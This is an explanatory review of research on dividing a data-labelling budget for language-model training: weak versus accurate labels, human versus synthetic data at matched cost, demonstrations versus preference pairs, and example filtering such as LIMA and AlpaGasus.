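| $257 | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 accurate | 77% | 77% |
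| $1,025 | 30% | 420 weak, 980 accurate | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 accurate | 87% | 88% |

A team with $257 could buy 2,570 weak labels, 257 accurate ones, or a mixture. The best mixture had nine weak labels for every accurate one, so about $122, or 47% of the budget, went to weak labels. With a budget of $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to weak labels.

### Why there are three regimes

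Mallen and Belrose call the three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. Averaged over five tasks, the quantity-dominant regime covered budgets up to about $64. That budget buys 64 accurate labels, but some must be used for validation, and the rest are too few to train the model. It could instead buy 640 weak labels, which move the model in the right direction even though many of them are wrong.

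At budgets of $256 to $512, the best plan is to buy a large batch of weak labels and spend the rest on accurate ones. A team can afford enough weak labels at these budgets to get nearly all the improvement they can provide, and after that, $10 spent on ten accurate labels helps more than $10 spent on 100 weak ones. From about $1,024, a team can buy enough accurate labels for all of training, and the weak-label stage no longer helps. This threshold is approximate, since the three-task average in the table still includes a few weak labels at $1,025.

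The (2p − 1)² rule from the theory of noisy labels would not have predicted the switch to accurate labels, because it assumes random errors. Under the rule, the ten weak labels that $1 buys are worth 1.6 clean ones at 70% accuracy, so a team should prefer weak labels at every budget. But a small model tends to make mistakes on the same kinds of question, so buying more of its labels also gives the student more chances to learn those mistakes.

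*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) later found a similar pattern in small networks as the number of weak labels increased. A student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples memorised them and did about as well as its teacher on new examples, while a student trained on 2,000 surpassed the teacher. With 20,000, the student improved early but got worse when training went on too long.

Mixing also has theoretical support. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for simple linear learners, weak supervisors plus some clean labels can beat every method that uses the clean labels alone. This happens when clean labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and the best combination of weak supervisors captures most of the right answer. Both conditions plausibly hold in the mixed regime.

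The exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern. Runs with different random seeds typically varied by one to three points, and the table shows the split that turned out best at each budget. A team has to choose its split in advance, so it would probably do slightly worse.

### Changing the price, the labels and the model

The price of weak labels mattered most when the budget was small. When a weak label cost $0.50 instead of $0.10, accuracy on a $257 budget fell from 77% to 63%. On a $1,025 budget it fell only from 82% to 80%, with all of the money going to accurate labels, and on a $4,097 budget it did not change.

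Mallen and Belrose also replaced the small labelling model with one eight times its size. The larger model produced better labels, so training on weak labels alone worked better and the mixture of weak and expert labels had less of an advantage. A team with a fairly reliable source of cheap labels therefore has less reason to pay for expert ones if its budget is in the middle range.

However, a source's error rate doesn't fully determine how useful its labels are. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent, and so can't learn, the supervisors' largest error. They also show that which case applies can't be determined from unlabelled data alone. To choose between two groups of cheap workers, a team would do better to train a model on each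 group's labels and test both models on a small set of accurate labels.

Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose compared models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reached 92% with ten accurate labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels did not help at any budget. That result is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model further after pretraining, and its fine-tuning service may include its own optimisations.

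*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives a more recent estimate for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Curves fitted to results on smaller models predict that a probe needs 14,900 labels to reach an error of 0.13 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both options take about the same amount of compute, so if people have to supply the labels, using the larger model would roughly halve the cost of annotation.

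### Using the same labels better

Mallen and Belrose found that fine-tuning with a few-shot prompt, in this case two weakly labelled examples placed before the question, could raise accuracy at no extra labelling cost. With a $65 budget, accuracy rose five points to 75%, close to what four times the budget achieved without the prompt. There was no gain at $257, and a gain of only one or two points at larger budgets. Whether the examples in the prompt had accurate or weak labels made little difference, so accurate labels are better saved for fine-tuning. Prompting without fine-tuning stayed at 58% however large the budget was, though it was the only method with a result at $5.

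They also tried using the accurate labels on the items the model was least certain about after the weak stage, meaning those it gave a probability closest to 0.5. With a $257 budget, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and it made no difference at the other budgets. The method also makes the experts wait until the first stage of training has finished. Studies of other ways to choose items give a better idea of whether such selection helps.

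Burns and colleagues changed the loss to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also did not help in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, which used much smaller models than Burns and colleagues did.

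### How far the results reach

All of these tasks have two possible answers, and a model did all of the weak labelling. A tired or hurried person may make different mistakes, which might be easier or harder for a student model to imitate. The tests also weren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, so they don't show which labels a team should buy when it needs a model that is almost never wrong. The models date from 2024, and by 2026 a team probably wouldn't need to buy labels for questions this easy. The dollar thresholds are therefore not very useful for planning, but the reason for the switch between regimes could well apply to harder tasks.

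That reason depends on the model already having the relevant knowledge. Mallen and Belrose argue that it had this knowledge, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples improved its answers to unrelated questions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent capability, which may take very little data, from teaching a new one, which takes more. The two can look identical before training, since a model may fail a test in either case. A team paying specialists to teach a model something new shouldn't count on the model to learn the right answers despite the errors in cheap labels.

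Later attempts to get more out of weak labels have had mixed results. In one successful case, *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gave each weak label a trust score and trained only on labels that scored well. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the resulting models matched and sometimes beat models trained on the correct labels. If this holds more widely, filtering cheap labels could reduce spending on accurate ones.

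In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preference data and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents given the same problem then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so accurate labels guided the search even though none were used in training. Another of the agents' top methods improved a production-scale model by half a point, which is within the noise.

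### Extensions to written responses

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) provide the closest extension to instruction tuning in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They had small models write responses to mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions, then trained larger models on those responses. The larger models again outperformed the small ones on every task, but performed much worse than the same larger models trained on correct responses.

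They then compared two ways of using a further round of unreliable judgements about which of two responses is better. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the model directly on such comparisons, and it gave little or no improvement. The model had to stay close to its starting point to avoid learning the errors in the comparisons, which also kept it from unlearning the errors in its original training data.

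The alternative uses the comparisons to repair the training data:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new response with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing response where the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the dataset per round.
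5. Train a fresh model on the updated dataset, and repeat.

This outperformed DPO in all four settings with simulated annotators. The comparisons were necessary, because replacing responses without them made the models worse.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped woodland. A model trained on the workers' responses correctly described a machine-learning method, and the annotator chose the model's response. Workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. Repairing the data improved the model in both rounds. With DPO, the model improved slowly or levelled off, depending on the settings.

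On reasoning tasks, models may need good examples before weak supervision helps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards, under three kinds of weak supervision: few training problems, noisy rewards, and proxy rewards that require no correct answers. A small Llama model learned substantially only if it had first been fine-tuned on worked reasoning; fine-tuning on final answers was not enough. With noisy rewards, it also needed extra pretraining on relevant text. Mallen and Belrose used the opposite order, with weak labels first and accurate ones second, so the best order may depend on whether the model can already do the task.

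Ye and colleagues did not set a budget, but their time limits allow a rough estimate of the labour involved. Writing 1,000 responses at one to two minutes each takes 17 to 33 hours. Each round of 1,000 comparisons, at 30 seconds to a minute each, adds 8 to 17 hours, about half as long. Two rounds of repair would roughly double the labour. The study did not test whether the workers would have produced a better dataset by spending those extra hours on the original responses.

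## Experiments comparing human and machine-written data at equal cost

The weak labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiments cost a tenth as much as accurate ones. When a language model writes the whole example, the price gap can be closer to a hundredfold, and the result of a comparison can depend on whether it matches the number of examples or their total cost. Suppose a human-written example costs $1.00 and a synthetic (machine-written) one costs $0.01. An experiment that trains one model on 1,000 human examples and another on 1,000 synthetic ones compares $1,000 of data with $10 of data. If the first model does better, the human examples are more useful individually, but a team with $1,000 to spend still doesn't know which kind to buy, because the same money would have bought 100,000 synthetic examples.

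Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, made an early comparison that took cost into account. They gave three example tasks to text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and had it write a fourth and then answer it. Starting from 15 examples, they collected about 68,000 new ones. In a random sample of 200, 56.5% were correct, 21.5% had wrong answers, 17.5% had an input that did not fit the instruction, and the rest had instructions that made no sense.

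Honovich and colleagues then trained two copies of an 11-billion-parameter model, one on 64,000 of these generated examples and one on 64,000 from Super-Natural Instructions, a human-curated collection. On held-out tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, the human data did slightly better, scoring 54.0 against 51.9 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The generated data did better when they compared the models by the cost of their data. They estimated that a generated example cost about $0.02 and assumed that a human one cost $0.50. At those prices, the 64,000 generated examples cost $1,280, which would buy only 2,560 human examples. On LMentry, a test of basic language skills, the generated data did better even with equal numbers of examples, scoring 42.0 against 34.6.

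The $0.02 price excludes what OpenAI had already spent tuning text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. When the original GPT-3 wrote both the tasks and the answers, a model trained on 2,000 examples scored 4.1. When GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 answered them, the score was 44.2. A team that rents a finished model can ignore the cost of this tuning, but its examples still depend on it.

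### What a small amount of human data is worth

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the training set size fixed and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets covering two tasks: checking a claim against a passage and answering a question about a passage. They generated the synthetic examples with GPT-3.5 and trained Llama 3 8B.

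On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. The most extreme case was CoQA, a set of conversational questions, where the trained model scored 47.9 with all human data, 44.5 with 90% synthetic data and 18.2 with only synthetic data. On QAConv, which has questions about emails and discussions, the scores were 35.1, 34.8 and 30.2.

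Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last few percent of human data, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets. Including 125 human examples improved on the purely synthetic set every time. With 1,000 examples in total, a small human share helped less reliably.

Some of this benefit probably comes from learning the conventions of a particular dataset. For example, the synthetic answers were longer than the human ones, and extra words lower a score based on overlap with a reference. When Ashok and May trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on a different one, human data was still better (83.0% against 76.0% on the FEVER dataset), but accuracy declined steadily as the synthetic share rose, with no sharp drop when synthetic data replaced the last few human examples. A team that can afford only a hundred or so human examples should therefore take them from the task it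 cares about.

To put a price on the benefit, Ashok and May trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

score = a₀ + a₁ · log(number of synthetic examples).

The researchers added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, then used the curve of score against synthetic set size to find how many extra synthetic examples would have produced the same score. Dividing that number by 200 gives the break-even ratio of human to synthetic price per example. If the actual ratio is lower, adding human examples is the cheaper way to get the same improvement.

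| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed (median) | Break-even ratio (median) | Break-even ratio (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 | 87 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 | 88 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 | 1,410 |

Ashok and May give a ratio of 73 for WANLI, but their counts imply a ratio between 85 and 88. The sentence that gives the figure of 73 also swaps the two prices.

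Going by the medians, at Honovich and colleagues' price ratio of 25, human examples would be worth buying on every dataset except FEVER, where more data of either kind soon stopped helping. At a ratio of 100, they would be worth buying only on FairyTaleQA. The FairyTaleQA figures rely on extending the curve a long way, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally. All of the ratios apply only to the first 200 human examples added to a synthetic set, so they can't be used to decide whether a team should buy 10,000.

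### Matched budgets from $100 to $13,000

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compares models trained on human-written and machine-written data bought with the same budgets. The experiments used three base models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks, giving helpful answers in conversation and summarizing Reddit posts.

The training data was all preference data. Each model went through SFT on the preferred response from each pair and then DPO on the pairs, so the experiment is only partly about instruction tuning. "Human" refers mainly to who chose between the responses. In HelpSteer3, the best human source for helpfulness, annotators compared responses written by AI assistants.

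Banerjee and colleagues estimated the cost of a human pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers rather than on the actual cost of these datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two candidate responses, and a larger judge model voted 32 times on which response was better. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

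About 99% of that money went on judging. Generating a helpfulness pair cost roughly half as much as a single vote, and when items are that cheap, the theory of repeated labels favours one vote each. The helpfulness data would then have cost about a twentieth as much. Its labels would have been less reliable, but probably not by much, since on average 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority.

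| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The win rate was the share of 2,048 test prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, and OLMo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

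Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best result from synthetic data for Llama and Qwen but not for OLMo. Banerjee and colleagues did not test HelpSteer3 between $1,000 and $13,000, so the budget at which human data matches synthetic data is unknown.

The uncertainty in the human price matters little here. Banerjee and colleagues varied it from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. If catching up takes all 10,000 human pairs, they would have to cost about four cents each to match the price of $400 of synthetic data.

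The choice of test matters more, because Banerjee and colleagues modelled the synthetic conversations on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), matched their lengths to it, and took the test prompts from it too. HelpSteer3 was not modelled on HH, and its examples are several times longer. Some of the synthetic data's early lead may therefore come from fitting the test better, which is a real benefit of generating data to order.

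### The summarization results

On summarization, human data did worse than synthetic data even though it came from TL;DR, the same collection as the test posts. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, and small amounts of human data made its summaries worse.

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
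| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A team that spent $300 on this data would have halved the model's win rate, and would have had to spend about $7,800 to restore it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set disrupts an existing skill before there is enough data to improve on it. OLMo and Llama could barely summarize at the start, so they had almost no skill to disrupt.

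The reference summaries come from the same collection as the human training data, so a model that learned to write exactly like that data would win about half of its comparisons. This would explain the win rates near 50%. SFT on the human data moves a model toward that rate, though DPO can raise it further. SFT on synthetic data does not have this effect. Whether a 72% win rate means better summaries depends on how accurately the judge model assesses quality.

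### Why synthetic data stops helping

Every synthetic pair in the experiment came from one small generator and one judge model. Banerjee and colleagues think further pairs contributed less and less new information, and that continued training on them eventually did harm. They also found an easily measured warning sign in the share of responses that stop before finishing their last sentence. For OLMo on helpfulness, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. They recommend a full evaluation when the share jumps, though further training may still be harmful even if it stays flat.

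*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on the cause, because the researchers varied what they asked the generator to write. From a set of seed questions, they used Llama 3.1 70B to produce new answers to the same questions, rephrased questions with answers, or new questions with answers. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 100,000 of these examples. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

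| Seed questions | What the model generated | 1,000 examples | 25,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | New answers | 25.9% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| 100 | New questions | 26.8% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| 7,500 | New answers | 29.6% | 59.9% | 65.8% |
| 7,500 | New questions | 27.8% | 58.9% | 68.2% |

With 100 seed questions, adding new answers soon stopped improving accuracy, but adding new questions still improved it at 100,000 examples. On a database-query task with the same number of seeds, accuracy with new answers was 49.3% at 10,000 examples but fell to 40.7% at 100,000. This suggests that more synthetic data stops helping once it adds no more variety, and that how soon this happens depends on how the data is made.

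Generating a new question takes about twice as many model calls as generating a new answer, so new answers are the better choice at first. With 100 seeds, new questions became the better choice somewhere between 27 and 51 examples per seed. With 1,000 seeds or more, they became the better choice at about 17 examples per seed on average.

Seed questions may be a good use of an annotation budget. With 100,000 generated examples, going from 100 to 7,500 seeds raised accuracy by 15 points, even when the model wrote new questions. Chan and colleagues took their seeds from existing datasets and did not price them, but a question without an answer should cost less to write than a full example.

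### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data on a $13,000 budget, spending 95% to 99% of the money on human pairs. Although synthetic data may be best early and human data best late, the mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources in almost every case, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summarization was 52–56% with the mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

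Because synthetic pairs cost much less than human ones, they outnumber human pairs even in mixtures that spend most of the budget on human data. For helpfulness, spending 95% of the budget on human data and 5% on synthetic data buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones. A 99/1 split still buys almost 13,000 synthetic pairs alongside 9,900 human ones. Since the mixtures kept nearly all of the human data, the added synthetic pairs must have interfered with it.

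This seems to conflict with Ashok and May's finding that adding 125 human examples improves a synthetic set. Their human examples came from the same dataset as the test, while those from HelpSteer3 did not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the TL;DR data also matched its test and mixing still failed.

The order of training may also matter. Mallen and Belrose trained on cheap labels first and accurate ones afterwards, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined the two sources in a single training set. Banerjee and colleagues did not test a few hundred dollars of synthetic data followed by a small, carefully chosen human set, though they suggest studying small amounts of targeted human data in future work. Their result is a reason not to pool the two sources, but it doesn't rule out training on one and then the other.

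### An unreliable human source

The human datasets differed from one another almost as much as human data differed from synthetic data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains pairs of Reddit comments and treats one as better if it got a higher score despite being posted later. Models trained on SHP performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to repair the Reddit dataset by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, requiring the better comment to score more than twice as high as the other, and allowing one pair per post. This did not close the gap with HelpSteer3. The problem probably lies in how the preferences arose, because Reddit comments also gain points for humor and visibility and are written in a different style from an assistant's answers. HelpSteer3's annotators, by contrast, followed written guidelines.

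HH came between the two, even though the test prompts were drawn from it. This result is less certain because the paper's appendix describes HH as used only for evaluation. SHP also shows the limits of assuming one price for all human data, since nobody was paid $1.30 a pair to label it and it would not have been worth buying at any price.

### Demonstrations or preferences

A team can also spend its money on demonstrations (written responses for the model to imitate) instead of preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a budget between the two. They did more than 1,000 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the budget, and preference pairs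 made up the rest.

Below about 1,000 examples, buying only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixes included more preference pairs, often about three for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics, and the DPO loss helps to explain why. For a prompt with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

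L = −log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log[P(y⁺)/P_ref(y⁺)] − log[P(y⁻)/P_ref(y⁻)].

P is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and P_ref is the probability that a frozen copy, made before DPO began, gives that response. σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy.

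An untuned base model often answers a mathematics problem with a single number and no working. DPO must then teach it to write step-by-step solutions while keeping it close to a copy of the base model, which rarely writes them. After training on 10,000 preference pairs and no demonstrations, one model answered a question about the price of some boots by repeating the same meaningless line of working. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it solved the problem in three steps. Across the mathematics tests, results improved by 15–20% when less than 10% of the budget was spent on demonstrations before DPO.

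These comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference, so the assumption is reasonable for simple tasks. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending the whole budget on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

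This affects how to read Banerjee and colleagues' results at small budgets. Their $1,000 bought 769 human preference pairs, but it would probably have been better spent on demonstrations alone, which are responses people write for the model to imitate. Human data might then have looked less weak.

### How precise the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the range of splits that work almost as well as the best one. If S(r) is the model's score when a share r of the budget goes to demonstrations, the near-optimal range for a tolerance ε is

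{ r : S(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · max S }.

They used the same four tasks and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and spent the rest of the budget on DPO or reinforcement learning. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 10%, the range of near-optimal splits usually covered 55–75% of all possible splits. This tolerance is generous, since 72% accuracy counts as near-optimal when the best split achieves 80%.

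In three settings that Wang and colleagues checked, an even split fell within the near-optimal range, at a tolerance of 5%, in 20%, 40% and 60% of cases. They instead propose trying five splits on a small model, finding the near-optimal range, and using its midpoint for the large model. The split chosen this way was within 5% of the large model's best score in 94.3% of cases.

The range generally widened as the price of a demonstration rose to as much as ten times that of a preference pair. In one mathematics test where demonstrations cost half as much as preference pairs, the range shrank to a single split for the smallest model.

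The five trial runs cost only about $2 in computing, but that figure leaves out annotation. Wang and colleagues run the trials at the full target budget, so they need a full budget's worth of demonstrations to test 100% demonstrations and a full budget's worth of preference pairs to test 0%. A team starting with no data would have to pay for both, which doubles its spending. The method makes more sense for a team that can run the trials on public data for a similar task, although Wang and colleagues did not test whether the best range carries over from one dataset to another.

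### Whether model judges favour model-like text

Banerjee and colleagues used a model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge which responses were better. Models also generated their synthetic data, and another judge model chose the preferred responses. If models share preferences that people don't, the evaluation would favor synthetic data for matching them.

To check the judge, two of the researchers each labelled the same 50 comparisons per task.

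| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and judge | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 50 comparisons, each percentage is uncertain by about 11 to 14 points either way. On summarization, the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance, so their judgments are a weak standard for evaluating the judge.

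Agreement rates also don't show which way the judge errs. A judge that disagrees with people a quarter of the time could err at random or mostly in favour of models trained on synthetic data. On summarization, Llama trained on synthetic data leads by 13 points, and a consistent bias of that size could go unnoticed in a sample this small. A better check would be to have people directly compare the outputs of models trained on human-written data and models trained on synthetic data.

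A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarization comparisons. The results therefore don't depend entirely on one model, but the two judges could share a bias.

The known bias of model judges toward longer answers can't explain the results. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data wrote 82 tokens on average, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3. On summarization, the judge was instructed to penalize padding and repetition, so the synthetic-trained models probably benefited from their shorter outputs.

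The early advantage of synthetic data appears even without a model judge. Honovich and colleagues found it using reference answers and exact rules, and Chan and colleagues saw synthetic data level off on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen models trained on human TL;DR data got worse at summarization before they got better, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries. No comparable evidence supports the claim that human data never catches up on summarization. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge summarization and helpfulness and reported no check against human raters, so their results on those tasks are less reliable than their results on mathematics and instruction following.

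Scores based on reference answers can be biased in the other direction. A model trained on human answers learns their length and wording, which raises its score when the references come from the same writers. The sharp drop that Ashok and May found when they removed the last human examples from their question-answering sets may partly reflect this bias. Their fact-checking results are less exposed to it because the model only has to classify whether a claim is supported.

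## Experiments on how strictly to filter a fixed pool

Two studies in 2023 made a strong case for training on very few examples from an existing pool. Later experiments compared filtered sets with random samples of the same size, and much of filtering's advantage disappeared.

### LIMA and "less is more"

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and added 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The prompts ranged widely, but the responses shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

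Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with responses by text-davinci-003.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They argue that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples would be enough.

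LIMA and Alpaca differ in authorship, length and subject matter as well as quality, so comparing them can't show why LIMA did better. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran three smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. To test quality, they trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored half a point higher. To test diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange did better, though the two sites also differ in other ways. To test quantity, they trained on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples, and the scores did not improve.

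The filters in the quality test selected for more than correctness. An answer needed at least ten net votes and between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and it could not use the first person or refer to other answers. Any of these rules could have produced some of the half-point gain. All the examples in the quantity test came from one site. Adding a new kind of example did help. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%.

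In the tests, additional good examples of the same kind made no measurable difference, which is a reason not to pay for them, but they did no harm either. This is a weaker claim than the one many readers took from the title, that a few good examples teach a model better than many ordinary ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents it the stronger way, comparing LIMA to a student who learns more from a teacher's simple advice than from days with poor materials, and credits the small set with better generalization. LIMA was also not necessarily cheap, since Zhou and colleagues put no price on their own work and describe the effort of writing such examples as hard to scale up.

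### AlpaGasus and the score threshold

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, replaced hand curation with a judge model. They gave ChatGPT each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples and asked it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5. The training set S then consists of every example x in the pool V whose score G(x) reaches a threshold τ:

S = {x in V : G(x) ≥ τ}.

Raising τ makes the filter stricter, but only in coarse steps, because ChatGPT gave scores in half-point increments and most examples fell on a few values. The Humpback project applied the same idea to text from the web. The last column below shows what each kept example would have cost if people had written the pool at an invented price of $1.00 per example.

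| Threshold | Examples kept | Kept share | Cost per kept example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52,002 | 100% | $1.00 |
| 4.0 | about 39,000 | 75% | $1.33 |
| 4.5 | 9,229 | 18% | $5.63 |

No threshold would have kept 20,000 examples, so the experiment can't show whether that would have been better than 9,229.

With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on the 9,229 examples beat models trained on all 52,002 on four sets of test prompts. They also beat models trained on a random 9,000. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. The looser threshold of 4.0 helped on two of the four test sets and made little difference on the others.

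When Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 selected examples, the models did worse than the one trained on all of them. "Less is more" is therefore a misleading summary here too, because the improvement came from removing poor examples, and having more good examples still helped.

The advantage was also much smaller on tests with fixed answers. On three of the four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data led the full-data model by less than one point. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the full-data model did better, scoring 40.9% against 38.8%.

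### What a score can favour by accident

AlpaGasus was weaker at coding, which Chen and colleagues traced to the filter. The filter kept only 12% of the coding examples in the pool (85 of 718), compared with 18% of all examples. A single threshold can unintentionally change the mix of subjects. A quota for each subject would prevent this.

An example can also score low without being faulty. At the same threshold of 4.5, ChatGPT accepted only 13,721, or about a quarter, of the responses that GPT-4, a stronger model, had written to the Alpaca instructions. It rejected about four in five of the examples in Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote, accepting 2,996 of 15,000. It is unlikely that all the rejected examples were wrong. Some may have been brief, or unlike the way ChatGPT writes. If GPT-4 shares ChatGPT's preferences, filtering with ChatGPT and evaluating with GPT-4 would overstate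 the improvement, although the human comparison suggests that some of it is real.

Other methods don't use a judge model and instead calculate scores from the loss of the model itself. A common one is the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

IFD = (average loss on the response, given the instruction) / (average loss on the response alone).

If a response has an average loss of 2.0 per token on its own and 1.0 after the instruction, its IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means the instruction barely helped the model predict the response, which the method treats as a sign that the example is difficult and therefore useful. But a response unrelated to its instruction would also score near 1.

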